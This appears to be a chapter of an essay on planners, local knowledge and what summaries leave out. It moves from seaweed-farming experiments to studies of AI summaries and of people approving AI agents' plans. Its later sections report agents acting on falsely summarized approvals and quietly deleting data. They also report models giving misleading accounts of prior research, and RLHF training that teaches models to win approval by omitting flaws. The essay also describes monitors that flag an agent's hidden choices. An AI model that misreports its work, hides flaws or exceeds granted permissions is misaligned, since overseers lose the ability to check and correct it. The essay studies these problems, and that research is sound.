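Villagers in the Indonesian experiment had information that the formula left out, but seaweed farmers on Nusa Penida, off Bali, knew less about part of their own work than they could have. They had grown seaweed for an average of 18 years. A crop takes 35 to 40 days, so many had probably seen well over a hundred harvests. To plant a crop, they cut seaweed from the last harvest into pieces called pods and tie them at intervals along lines in shallow water.

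In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) asked 489 of these farmers about their methods. Nearly all could say how far apart they set their lines and what the best distance was. But 86 per cent couldn't say how large their pods were, and 87 per cent wouldn't guess the best size.

This alone doesn't prove ignorance, because a farmer might have a feel for the right size without being able to give it in grams, just as Polanyi's cyclist can't describe how he balances. So the researchers tested the pods with 117 randomly chosen farmers, using ten lines of each farmer's own plot. For 65 farmers, they sorted the pods each had cut as usual into small, medium and large, and planted each size on separate lines. For the other 52, they planted pods of fixed weights and also compared two distances between pods.

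The farmers had not found the best pod size through practice. Pods from a single plot typically differed by about 39 grams, more than a third of their average weight. In the first group, the median farmer's predicted income was 7 per cent higher with the best of his own three sizes than with his average size, and 23 per cent higher than with his worst. In the second group, which tried a wider range of sizes, the median predicted gain over the farmer's average size was 38 per cent. These are projections from the trial at past prices, and nobody measured the farmers' later incomes.

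The farmers had been right about spacing. Earlier advisers had recommended setting pods further apart, but about 80 per cent of the farmers in the trial did better with 15 centimetres, which most already used, than with 20. A planner who overrode all local practice would have improved pod size but made the spacing worse. The best pod size also varied from farmer to farmer, so one official weight for the whole island would have been wrong for many of them.

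The farmers had helped with the planting and weighing and had seen all the raw results, but a few months later they had not significantly changed their pods. The researchers then gave each farmer a short table of the returns from different sizes on his own plot and talked him through it. About two months later, this had raised the share of farmers who reported changing a technique by 16 percentage points. Their pods were about 7 grams heavier relative to those of farmers outside the trial.

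The evidence on size is weaker than it sounds. The 7-gram difference was only marginally significant, and it was not significant in a stricter analysis that compared each farmer with himself. Pods outside the trial had shrunk since the first survey, so the trial farmers' pods were heavier partly because they had shrunk less. An average also isn't a very good measure here, because about 30 per cent of the farmers in the first group learned that their smallest pods did best. The strongest result is that the trial farmers' pods grew by nearly 7 grams between the two surveys while the others' shrank by about 2, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

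*The Impact of Information Provision on Farmer Decision Making in Indonesia* is a short account by J-PAL, a network of economists who run such experiments. It leaves out the marginal significance and reports the median gain of 38 per cent as an average.

Hanna and colleagues explain the farmers' failure to notice pod size with a model of limited attention. A farmer can't watch everything that might affect a crop, so he watches what he believes matters. If he wrongly believes that pod size doesn't matter, he won't notice the sizes he plants and can't connect them with his harvests. More experience won't correct the belief, because he still won't collect the evidence against it. The model also explains why raw results made little difference but a table helped. The table contained only information the farmers had already seen, but it put pod size next to yield.

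The alternative explanations are less convincing. If the farmers couldn't do the sums, they should have got the spacing wrong as well. If cutting evenly sized pods was not worth the trouble, the table should not have changed their minds.

### When to trust the people on the spot

The people closest to the work added most where the important facts varied from case to case and a distant office had no good way to record them. Inspectors in Gujarat had some idea which plants polluted heavily, and aid workers in a fragile country could see that last year's plan no longer made sense. Hayek's "man on the spot" has the same advantage, but it is useful only if he wants what the planner wants or the planner accepts his aims. The Indonesian villagers had information that was in some respects better than what the formula used, yet they did slightly worse by the government's standard because they used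 it to help the people they considered poor.

Simple rules did well when somebody could state the goal in advance and measure it, as with surveyed consumption. They also did well when people needed a shared decision that none of them could make alone, such as where to put the roads in a new neighbourhood. The alternative matters as much as the rule, so there is no single answer to whether rules work better than discretion. A formula using 49 facts can compete with neighbours' knowledge, but assigning inspections by lottery ignores what inspectors know.

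Local people can also overlook important factors, and Scott says less about this than he should. The seaweed farmers had everything that practical knowledge is supposed to require, including long experience, quick results and their own money at stake, but they had no reason to compare one pod with another. The farmers who complained to Mao about sparrows had overlooked the insects in much the same way. Hanna and colleagues give the example of doctors, who for years had the data they needed to prevent infections in operating rooms but didn't recognize the importance of sterile conditions until they accepted the germ theory of disease. Asking local people is a poor remedy, because they will sincerely report that the neglected factor doesn't matter. A small trial can show that it does, if the people running the trial think to vary it.

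Outsiders who do find something must still persuade people to act on it. Only about 10 per cent of the seaweed farmers said they would change their methods on the advice of a government, a charity or a friend, while about 40 per cent said they would after seeing results from other plots. Their caution about advice seems sensible, given what advisers had told them about spacing.

These findings bear on Scott's claim that planners need practical knowledge, but barely on his four conditions for disaster. No ruler forced the schemes through regardless of the consequences, and the sums at stake were mostly small. The Tanzanian neighbourhoods are a partial exception because Tanzania was then a one-party state, but nobody was forced to live in them.

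The studies also test rules and discretion rather than plan descriptions. None of them examines whether an official would approve a plan after reading a short description but refuse it after reading a much longer one. Gujarat's inspectors could make good use of knowledge that never appeared in a report, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if somebody had tried to write it down. The seaweed study comes closest, because the researchers varied whether farmers received a summary, and the summary helped. But that summary described the farmers' own past harvests and focused on the one factor the researchers knew they had missed. An official who summarizes a plan for approval usually doesn't know what the approver is overlooking, and may be overlooking it too. To measure the effect of what a description leaves out, researchers would have to keep the plan the same, change only the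 description, and see whether the approver's decision changed.

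## Experiments on what summaries leave out

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with company reports instead of plans. Language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made decisions based on either a full report or a short summary of it, which was also written by a language model. The researchers counted how often the decision changed.

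### Company reports in 20 points

Lee and colleagues collected 300 quarterly filings, in which managers explain a company's results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss the results with analysts. The documents came from the first three quarters of the 2025 financial year and from companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American firms. A model cut each document to exactly 20 bullet points, about 4 per cent of its original length.

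Another model then judged what the report implied for the company's shares over the next quarter. It gave probabilities for a loss of more than 5 per cent, a gain of more than 5 per cent, and anything in between. Lee and colleagues treated the most likely outcome as the model's decision. They counted a flip when the decision based on the bullets differed from the decision based on the full report.

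A fairly small shift in probabilities can cause a flip. Suppose a model reads a full filing and puts 20 per cent on a loss, 35 per cent on the middle outcome and 45 per cent on a gain. After it reads the bullets, those figures become 25, 45 and 30 per cent. Moving 15 percentage points has changed the decision. If the model had started at 70 per cent for a gain, losing 15 points would have left its decision the same. In the real filings, ordinary summaries moved about 15 points on average.

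Some decisions would change without any summary, because a model can answer differently when it reads the same text twice. Lee and colleagues measured this by having the models reread the full reports, and the decision changed for 7.0 per cent of the filings and 5.7 per cent of the calls. After an ordinary summary, it changed for 31.5 per cent of the filings and 24.9 per cent of the calls. These figures are averages for two decision models, which showed the same broad pattern.

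Some summarizing models made errors that tended to make the reader more optimistic about the companies, while other models' errors tended to make the reader more pessimistic. When two of the models summarized the same report, their summaries led to different decisions about a quarter of the time. An approver who relied on one such summary might reject a good plan or accept a bad one.

### What the bullets lost

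To find out why decisions changed, Lee and colleagues used a model to split each report into single facts and sort them into headline facts, context facts and boilerplate, such as legal and procedural text. A headline fact might be that sales rose by 8 per cent. A context fact helps the reader interpret the headline, for instance that most of the rise came from one order that won't be repeated. Context facts made up 25 per cent of the facts in the full filings but only 9 per cent of those in the summaries.

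Lee and colleagues then added some of the missing facts back to summaries that had flipped a decision. Restoring context facts brought back the original decision for 37 per cent of the flipped filings. Adding the same number of boilerplate facts, or randomly chosen facts from the same filing, did so for 16 to 19 per cent, so about half of the recovery would have happened with almost any extra text.

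The comparison with boilerplate is also less informative than it looks, because the sorting instructions defined context as any fact whose removal would change how the decision model read a headline, and boilerplate as any fact that wouldn't matter. If the sorting worked at all, context facts were bound to do better. The randomly picked facts are a fairer comparison because they could include headlines and context too.

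The pattern was weaker for earnings calls. The transcripts were shorter, so more of their facts fitted into 20 bullets and the summaries kept most of the context. Restoring missing context reversed 33 per cent of the flips, compared with 19 to 27 per cent for the other facts. Yet ordinary summaries flipped almost a quarter of the decisions on calls, so lost context can't be the whole explanation.

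### Better summaries of the same length

The ordinary instructions required the model to choose the 20 most material facts, put exactly one in each bullet and never combine them. This made it hard to keep a caveat, because it had to take up one of the 20 bullets, separate from the headline it qualified. The official in the example of the 20 wells followed nearly the same rule when he ranked every effect separately.

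Lee and colleagues also tried instructions that asked for the comparison, caveat or offsetting fact that gave each point its meaning. The summaries still had 20 bullets and were about as long as before. In the table, the last two rows show more elaborate methods:

| Decisions that changed | Filings | Earnings calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rereading the full report | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
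| Summary with instructions to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Better of two such summaries, after checks against the report | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Software that deletes words it rates as uninformative | 49.8% | 59.7% |

The new instructions removed about a third of the flips for filings, an improvement too large to attribute to chance. The improvement for calls was small enough that it could be due to chance.

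The new instructions to the summarizing model made two changes at once. One was a request for context. The other was a description of what the reader would have to decide, with a request to preserve the direction and strength of the report's overall signal. In the terms of Shannon's theory, this second change specified which errors would be serious. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from each change. In practice, using both may be enough, since an official who writes for a minister usually knows what the minister has to decide.

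Instructions alone don't guarantee a good summary. On an earnings call, managers of the defence company Lockheed Martin said the business it might win from Golden Dome, an American missile-defence project, was too uncertain to quantify, and warned that earlier write-downs on older programmes did not rule out further problems. Two models, both told to keep context, summarized the call. One named Golden Dome as a main source of new growth and left out the warning, while the other kept both qualifications. A decision model expected the shares to rise after reading the first summary, but expected little change after reading the second summary or the full call.

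Checking two summaries against the report and choosing the better one catches some cases like this. Lee and colleagues built an AI system that looked up the passages where two summaries disagreed and picked the summary that overclaimed less. The summaries it picked were clearly better than ordinary summaries of the filings, but not than single summaries written with instructions to keep context. When the system could also edit the summaries, it tended to make them worse.

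On a subset of 150 reports, Lee and colleagues varied the summary limit from 5 to 40 bullets. The probabilities moved less with longer summaries, but even at 40 bullets the decision changed far more often than it did on rereading.

The experiment treats whatever the model decided after reading everything as correct, so a flip counts as an error even if the shares later did what the reader of the summary expected. Lee and colleagues also provide some evidence on accuracy from a test of summaries in a commercial product that forecasts share returns. The forecasts' correlation with actual returns was 8.3 per cent higher with the checked summaries than with the full reports, and 23.8 per cent higher than with ordinary summaries. This means ordinary summaries lowered the correlation by about 13 per cent compared with the full reports. The gain over the full reports suggests that a good summary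 can improve a decision by removing distractions. However, several of the researchers work for financial firms, and the results are only relative changes in one product.

### Medical findings without their limits

Summaries of scientific studies lose a similar kind of information. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the texts they summarized. They looked for three changes that make a finding sound broader:

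- dropping a limit on who or what the finding covers, so that a result about some patients becomes a statement about patients;
- turning the past tense, which describes what happened in a study, into the present;
- turning a description of a result into advice.

One trial found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. A summary by the model LLaMA 3.3 described dulaglutide as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease, but omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

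Peters and Chin-Yee also tried asking the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many of 100 medical texts contained at least one broad conclusion:

| | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

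Most of the models did worse when asked for accuracy. Claude was the exception, and its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals even with the simple request. The instructions that worked for company filings said what kind of information to keep, rather than asking for accuracy in general. Among the models whose randomness Peters and Chin-Yee could control, broad conclusions were much less common at the least random setting.

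Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had already written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but the models' summaries were. Peters and Chin-Yee write in their abstract that the models' summaries were nearly five times more likely than the experts' to contain broad generalizations. That figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. If 30 of 100 expert summaries contained a broad generalization, that ratio would mean about 68 of 100 model summaries did, a little over twice as many.

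Peters and Chin-Yee point out that these writers were specialists writing for other specialists, and that a university press office might exaggerate more. Their test also measures grammar rather than harm, so it counts a change from "did not increase" to "does not increase" as an overgeneralization even if the wider claim is true.

Whether such wording misleads people depends on who reads it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people one-sentence findings with and without qualifications. Laypeople rated unqualified claims, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. A model that summarizes a study may therefore treat the unqualified claim as close to the qualified one, while a minister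 without scientific training may read it more broadly than the scientists meant. The result is also a reason for caution about Lee's experiment, since a model reader may react more strongly than an expert to a missing caveat.

### What models treat as important

Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, studied the order in which facts disappear as a summary gets shorter, which neither of these earlier studies shows. They had 13 models summarize the same documents, including 200 abstracts of medical trials, in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. For each length, they checked which questions about a trial a reader could still answer.

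Even 10-word summaries usually included the subject of the study and the condition it treated. The study's design and the statistical significance of its results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more, although the three physicians who rated the questions all gave statistical results the highest score for importance. By contrast, the summaries mentioned side effects fairly consistently when the abstracts reported them, though only about a quarter of the abstracts did.

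Each model's priorities barely changed when it summarized the same documents again, and they were broadly similar across models. Someone who knew these priorities could therefore have predicted much of what the models would leave out of a new abstract. Asking a model about its priorities is a poor way to learn them. When Trienes and colleagues had models rate the importance of each question, the ratings matched the models' actual summaries only loosely.

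The models' choices also matched the experts' ratings only weakly. But the experts often disagreed with one another, especially about astrophysics papers, and they rated questions instead of writing summaries. If they had faced a 20-word limit, they might have dropped the statistics too.

### Whether newer models do better

Most of the newer models in the 2025 comparison overgeneralized more than the older ones, and all the models tested are now out of date. Zyskind's *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gives the closest evidence on current systems, although it didn't repeat that study or limit length. Zyskind asked six leading systems whether anyone had already studied a research question. Forty of the questions came from papers that appeared after the systems were trained, so the right answer to those was no.

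When GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, had to answer yes or no, it was right 98 per cent of the time. In ordinary answers, it plainly called a question unstudied only 8 per cent of the time. Most of its other answers acknowledged that the question was open but said earlier papers had nearly answered it. Across the systems Zyskind examined for this, 34 of 43 claims that an earlier paper had nearly answered one of these questions were wrong. When the same systems checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

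The systems could therefore recognize the difference between the old work and the new question, but left it out of their answers. Better models don't seem to fix this problem. Across 22 models that read the same papers, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately, but the gap between their judgements and their answers was wider.

Zyskind narrowed the gap with a template that gave the model's separate judgement first, then used its check of the closest paper to say what that paper left unanswered. With this template, 95 per cent of Astra's answers stated plainly that the question was open. Telling the systems to begin with their judgement helped much less, because they still described the earlier papers in the same misleading way. AI models, not people, classified the answers, and some researchers might find a hedged answer clear.

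### People shorten badly too

Scientists leave out caveats when they summarize their own work. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) studied one language model and a small set of journals. At least in some fields, the model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section, though the same authors had written both.

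Comparisons between human and machine summaries don't consistently favour people. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians judged that AI summaries of simulated patient records avoided important omissions better than clinician-written ones did. This may be partly because the AI summaries kept more information overall. Clinicians agreed that they were free of superfluous information in only 40.5 per cent of ratings, compared with 91.9 per cent for the clinician-written summaries.

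Human writers add things too. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, an automated check of cancer research summaries found unsupported statements at a rate of 40.6 per cent in those that experts had written for patients and 9.6 per cent in scientific summaries by models. The two sets covered different material, and some of the experts' additions were probably useful explanations for patients, so the figures are poor evidence that people are less accurate than models. A check against the source can't by itself separate a helpful addition from a false one.

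Few experiments test what human readers take away from summaries. ASBMB's *Can AI help people trust scientists?* describes one in which people who read simple summaries by GPT-4 understood the research better, and could describe it in more accurate detail, than people who read the scientists' own summaries. Simpler wording can therefore leave readers with more information even when the text contains less. But August, Lo and colleagues (2024) found that readers who already knew a topic ignored more of the information in the simplest summaries, though they found them just as engaging. Both results concern comprehension and reading, so they don't show how often a summary would change a person's decision.

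### Summaries of summaries

A large plan may pass through several summaries before anyone approves it, as when a province summarizes its districts' reports and a ministry then summarizes the provinces' reports. If a caveat has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each of five summaries, independently of the others, it has about a 59 per cent chance of surviving all five. But the chances are unlikely to be independent. If every writer drops the same kinds of facts first, as the 13 models did, most of the loss may come in the first summary.

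*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, a 2015 paper by Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier, describes an experiment in which chains of ten people passed along information about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial agent. The message became shorter and less accurate, and the versions in different chains diverged. Participants' sense of the risk survived better than the facts, because they altered the message to fit what they already believed. An official who received a report through such a chain might learn that someone was worried but not why.

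AI agents use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. When an agent runs out of room for its history, it writes a handoff summary, loses most of the earlier record and continues from the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examined whether these summaries add permissions or restrictions that the record doesn't support. The tasks were artificial, and each came with a list of what the agent could do and whose approval it needed.

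In one task, an approver named Ben Mehta agreed to a name change and then withdrew his approval. The agent wrote in its summary that he had approved the change on one condition. Chu restarted the agent from that summary four times, and it made the change in two of those runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler, the agent never made the change.

Such errors were uncommon. In the main set of new tasks, two AI readers confirmed false restrictions in 1.2 per cent of one model's summaries and 2.4 per cent of another's. For false permissions, the rates were 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. All these rates may be too low, because the AI readers saw only summaries that a simple program had flagged, and a human checker counted more errors than they did. Both models were small, so the rates are weak evidence about the largest systems.

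The effects of false permissions are clearer than those of false restrictions. When Chu combined two sets of replays, an analysis he hadn't planned, removing false permissions cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set, they fell from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. He found no clear effect in his planned test of false restrictions. Agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119 with the false restriction removed.

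Chu traced many of the invented restrictions to reasoning that followed one vague sentence in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with one explaining where requirements come from cut the share of summaries with false restrictions from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent on new tasks. The agents still asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. A vague warning in a plan could cause similar errors if later readers fill in the details.

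Chu counted only what the summaries added. He cites work by Chen (2026) on what summaries drop, in which agents took prohibited actions after a summary had left out a safety rule. Together, the two studies suggest checking a summary against its source, first for missing limits and then for new claims.

### From filings to forests

In the experiments on summaries of company reports and scientific papers, the missing caveat was written in the source, so researchers could find it by comparing the two texts, and Lee's team could restore it. Their results therefore apply to the invented frost case only in the version where the ministry's agronomist has recorded the frost in an annex. In that version, asking the official for the caveats that matter to the minister's decision might well get the frost into the two pages.

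In the historical cases, planners did not know things such as how a second crop of spruce would grow or which Tanzanian fields held water in a dry year. Much of this knowledge was not in any document, so instructions to keep context in a summary could not have supplied it.

Even the groundnut scheme fits the experiments only partly. Written objections existed, but they were in other departments' papers, not in the report that Parliament received. Lee's improved instructions told the model to use only information in the source, so a model that followed them with the groundnut report would have faithfully summarized an overconfident plan. The summary could have included the objections only if someone had first decided to add them to the source material.

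The flip rate doesn't carry over to plans either. A model with three possible answers and no stake in any of them can change its decision after a small shift, but a minister such as Strachey, who had made up his mind on the train, might not change his even after a large one. The 31.5 per cent rate for filings is good evidence that short, accurate summaries can mislead a reader who is open to persuasion. To estimate how often they mislead approvers, researchers would need to use real planning files and people with a stake in the decision.

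Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that how much a summary removes matters less than whether the reader can recover what was removed. A minister could recover the agronomist's frost warning if the two-page summary cited the annex page where it appears. To learn what the herders know, somebody would still have to go to the valley and ask them.

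## People approving plans made by AI systems

Suppose an official asks an AI agent to analyse a survey of 1,000 farms. The agent proposes a six-step plan that includes cleaning the data, and the official approves it. The survey has complete records for 800 valley farms, which average 3 tonnes of wheat per hectare. The other 200 are hill farms that average 1 tonne, and their records lack a figure for fertilizer. The agent deletes the incomplete records, as analysts often do, and reports an average yield of 3 tonnes. With the hill farms included, the average would have been 2.6 tonnes.

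Nothing in the plan was false. The deletion appears in the agent's log, but the official had no reason to look for it there, and the log may be as long as a book.

Agents now take on work that would take a person days. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. GPT-4, released in 2023, succeeded half the time at tasks of about three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) puts the equivalent figure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. An agent that fails at half of its two-day tasks can't safely do them alone, but the person who approved its plan can't easily check the result, since redoing the work could take two days.

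### Users who trusted flawed plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Half could edit the assistant's plan before it went ahead, and the other half had to accept it as written. Within each half, some users checked and corrected every action as the assistant carried it out, while the rest let it run.

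Three of the six plans were flawed. Users said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and He and colleagues counted their trust as well placed if they trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. The ranges in the table cover the four groups:

| Task | Quality of original plan (1 to 5) | Trust well placed | Correct outcome, no user involvement | Correct outcome, users edited plan and checked actions |
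| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two currency trades | 2 | 11–27% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 11–21% | 78% | 75% |
| Television repair | 3 | 3–10% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarm | 5 | 80–97% | 95% | 82% |
| Flights | 5 | 82–90% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 75–85% | 6% | 22% |

On average, users correctly judged whether to trust a plan about 50 per cent of the time, the same score they would have got by trusting all six original plans without reading them.

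The currency plan failed because it put both trades the user wanted in a single step, and the assistant could carry out only one action per step. Without editing, the plan never completed the task. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet most users who could edit the plan didn't fix it. Editing improved the currency plan slightly but damaged the three plans that had been perfect, and average quality fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7.

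The results on trust are less damning than they look, because He and colleagues judged whether trust was warranted by the quality of the plan rather than by the outcome. The credit card plan had a flaw, but it worked 78 per cent of the time without any help, so trusting it was fairly sensible. By their measure, users were right to trust the trip plan, which was good, but the assistant then usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so approving the plan was of little use. Checking each action helped more, but most trips still went wrong.

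GPT-3.5-turbo is long out of date, and participants could earn only five pence for each good plan and each correct result. People spending their own money might read more carefully. But newer models write more polished plans, which should make it harder to spot a flaw from the way a plan is written.

### Asking reviewers what a plan assumes

Reviewers might do better if the software made them stop and think before approving. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks. Everyone saw the same plans and drafts, which GPT-4o had produced beforehand. Two plans were sound. The plan for analysing product reviews had a wrong step, the plan for reorganizing the minutes of a council meeting lacked an essential step, and the plan for summarizing a news article had irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, including any faults.

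Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were, then did what their group required, rated them again and wrote feedback:

- 45 people picked a step and said what the AI must have assumed when it chose that step. They could select an answer from a list or write their own.
- 50 people picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- 59 people did both exercises.
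- 60 people just clicked a button to proceed.

Ghosh and colleagues counted it as overreliance when someone accepted faulty work. Overreliance was least common among people who had looked for assumptions and most common among those who had done a what-if exercise, considering what might go wrong. The difference between these groups was statistically significant, but the difference between the assumptions group and people who just clicked a button was not. Looking for assumptions therefore worked better than the what-if exercise, but perhaps only because the latter made reviewers worse. Participants thought the what-if exercise was more helpful.

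A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. The assumptions group had 0.45 times the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. If 60 per cent of the control group's feedback had been accurate, about 40 per cent of the assumptions group's would have been. Yet the unadjusted figures put the assumptions group first, and the adjusted analysis reverses the order of all four groups. It also makes faulty plans easier to judge than sound ones, while the unadjusted figures show the opposite. One possible explanation is that someone coded accurate answers as inaccurate and vice versa. If so, this analysis would be the best evidence for the exercise. Until someone checks the data, this study alone is not enough reason to adopt it.

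The exercise also seems poorly suited to finding a missing step. Reviewers looked for assumptions behind the steps in the plan, and GPT-4o had written the list of possible answers. A reviewer might infer from these that something was absent, but only indirectly. Each type of fault appeared in just one task, so Ghosh and colleagues can't say whether omissions are harder to notice than errors.

### Finding the choices nobody showed the user

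A second AI system could read the agent's work and point out choices that the user might want to check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test how well language models do this in software projects. It has three parts with 100 examples each:

- *SpecGAP* uses programs whose task documents have lost some of their conditions. The monitor has to find behaviour in the program that the document no longer specifies, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions that could reverse a ranking.
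- *SilentSwap* uses programs in which the researchers changed five behaviours. Each program still passes its existing tests but no longer does what its document describes. One might accept answers with a similar meaning where the document requires an exact match.
- *FeedbackTrace* uses real conversations in which a person later objected to something a coding agent had done, such as deleting saved data. The monitor sees only what came before the objection and has to identify the decision that the user would want to check.

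Sun and colleagues tried eight models, first with direct access to the material and then with the evidence sorted into a graph. To build the graph from a conversation, ordinary software groups what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it replied, and links related activities. The table gives the worst and best model on each measure, where 1 would be perfect:

| What the measure scores | Direct access | With the graph |
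| --- | --- | --- |
| SpecGAP: finding the missing conditions without adding false ones | 0.123–0.494 | 0.218–0.558 |
| SpecGAP: asking the user good questions about them | 0.308–0.927 | 0.547–0.959 |
| SpecGAP: finding the relevant code | 0.171–0.501 | 0.360–0.603 |
| SilentSwap: identifying where the program changed, as AI judges saw it | 0.165–0.510 | 0.230–0.605 |
| SilentSwap: explaining what changed | 0.125–0.690 | 0.155–0.730 |
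| SilentSwap: overlap with the exact lines that changed | 0.262–0.560 | 0.408–0.708 |
| FeedbackTrace: matching the decision the user objected to | 0.258–0.513 | 0.280–0.518 |
| FeedbackTrace: giving valid, direct and sufficient evidence | 0.345–0.588 | 0.365–0.598 |
| FeedbackTrace: citing at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.340–0.550 | 0.370–0.610 |

The scores for matching a user's later objection are the most relevant to approval. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lowest with both methods. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest with direct access and GLM-5.3 with the graph, but neither scored much above 0.5. The graph helped monitors locate evidence more than it helped them identify which decision mattered.

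These scores may understate how much a monitor could help a user, because each example has only one reference answer and a monitor that pointed out a different doubtful choice would get little credit. But people object only to what they notice, so the benchmark can't include a decision like deleting the hill farms if the user never found out about it. AI judges scored six of the nine measures. GPT-6 Astra was not tested.

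Monitors were least reliable on the longest conversations, which people are also least likely to read. The conversations averaged about 54,000 tokens, or very roughly 40,000 words. Across three of the models, the chance of citing at least one correct piece of evidence fell from 0.667 in the shortest third to 0.422 in the longest. The graph added 0.108 in the longest third.

Sun and colleagues also connected the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks based on real problems. In one, data meant for testing a model had leaked into its training and produced a false improvement. Codex disclosed the key problem in all five tasks with the review tool and in none without it. Five selected cases can't show how often the tool would miss a problem or raise a false alarm.

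### How an agent differs from a ministry

The planners at Kongwa did not know how much clearing the roots would cost, so no summary of their papers could have included it. An agent that has worked through the files often has the decisive fact, as with the 200 hill farms. Leaving out known facts should therefore explain a larger share of bad approvals than it did in the historical cases, and better descriptions should prevent more of them. An agent still can't report something nobody has recorded, such as a late frost.

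An approver can also question an agent far more easily than Strachey could question the experts who had returned from Africa and staked their reputations on their plan. A user can ask an agent which assumption is most likely to ruin the result, get an answer in seconds and put the same question to a different model. The systems in Zyskind's experiment caught most of their own misleading claims when asked narrow questions, so such questions are worth asking. But an approver can ask a narrow question only about a problem they have thought of, and the official with the farm survey would have had to think of deleted records before asking about them.

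Trying a plan in stages is also easier with an AI agent. A forester had to wait eighty years to harvest one crop of spruce, whereas an agent can run an analysis on a copy of the data in minutes, and the user can discard the result. The kind of trial that the groundnut planners rejected would therefore take little time or effort. Payments and emails are harder to undo, however. A trial of one step also won't reveal harm that comes from many steps together, or from thousands of users running the same agent, just as a trial with ten wells would have shown a profit without revealing the harm from many more.

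### Plans selected for approval

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that people, or models of people's preferences, rate highly. These systems therefore get far more practice at winning approval than Costa had when the Brasília jury chose his plan as the most appealing of 26 entries. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that such training favours what is easy to measure, so systems may learn to persuade people instead of helping them learn what is true. He expected machine learning to widen the gap between people's ability to pursue goals that are easy to measure and their ability to pursue those that are not, because it can try an enormous number of strategies.

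Suppose reviewers approve 90 per cent of sound plans, 30 per cent of plans with a serious flaw that the description discloses, and 80 per cent of plans with the same flaw when the description omits it. Training on their approval then rewards the planner for fixing the flaw if it can, and for leaving it out of the description if it can't. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive the reviewers, because the planner only has to repeat whatever earned approval before.

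In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to judge a model's work. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the model's answers more convincing to people but not more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems.

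The experiment used small models and short time limits, and it tested answers rather than plans. Reviewers with a whole day might have caught many of the errors. But people who approve a plan based on a one-page description are more like reviewers with ten minutes than reviewers with a day.

Submitting only the most attractive plan can mislead approvers even without such training. Suppose that a plan's apparent merit equals its true merit plus an error caused by whatever its description leaves out, and that true merit and error are independent and follow the same bell curve. If a system writes 10 plans and submits the one that looks best, that plan will on average look 2.2 standard deviations of true merit better than a typical plan but be only 1.1 better. With 10,000 candidates, it will look 5.4 better and be 2.7 better. A wider search therefore produces a better plan but also leads the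 approver to overestimate it by more.

### Whether better planners widen the gap

People who worry about this expect descriptions to leave out more of the plan as AI planners improve, because a more capable agent makes more decisions while the approver has the same amount of time to read about them.

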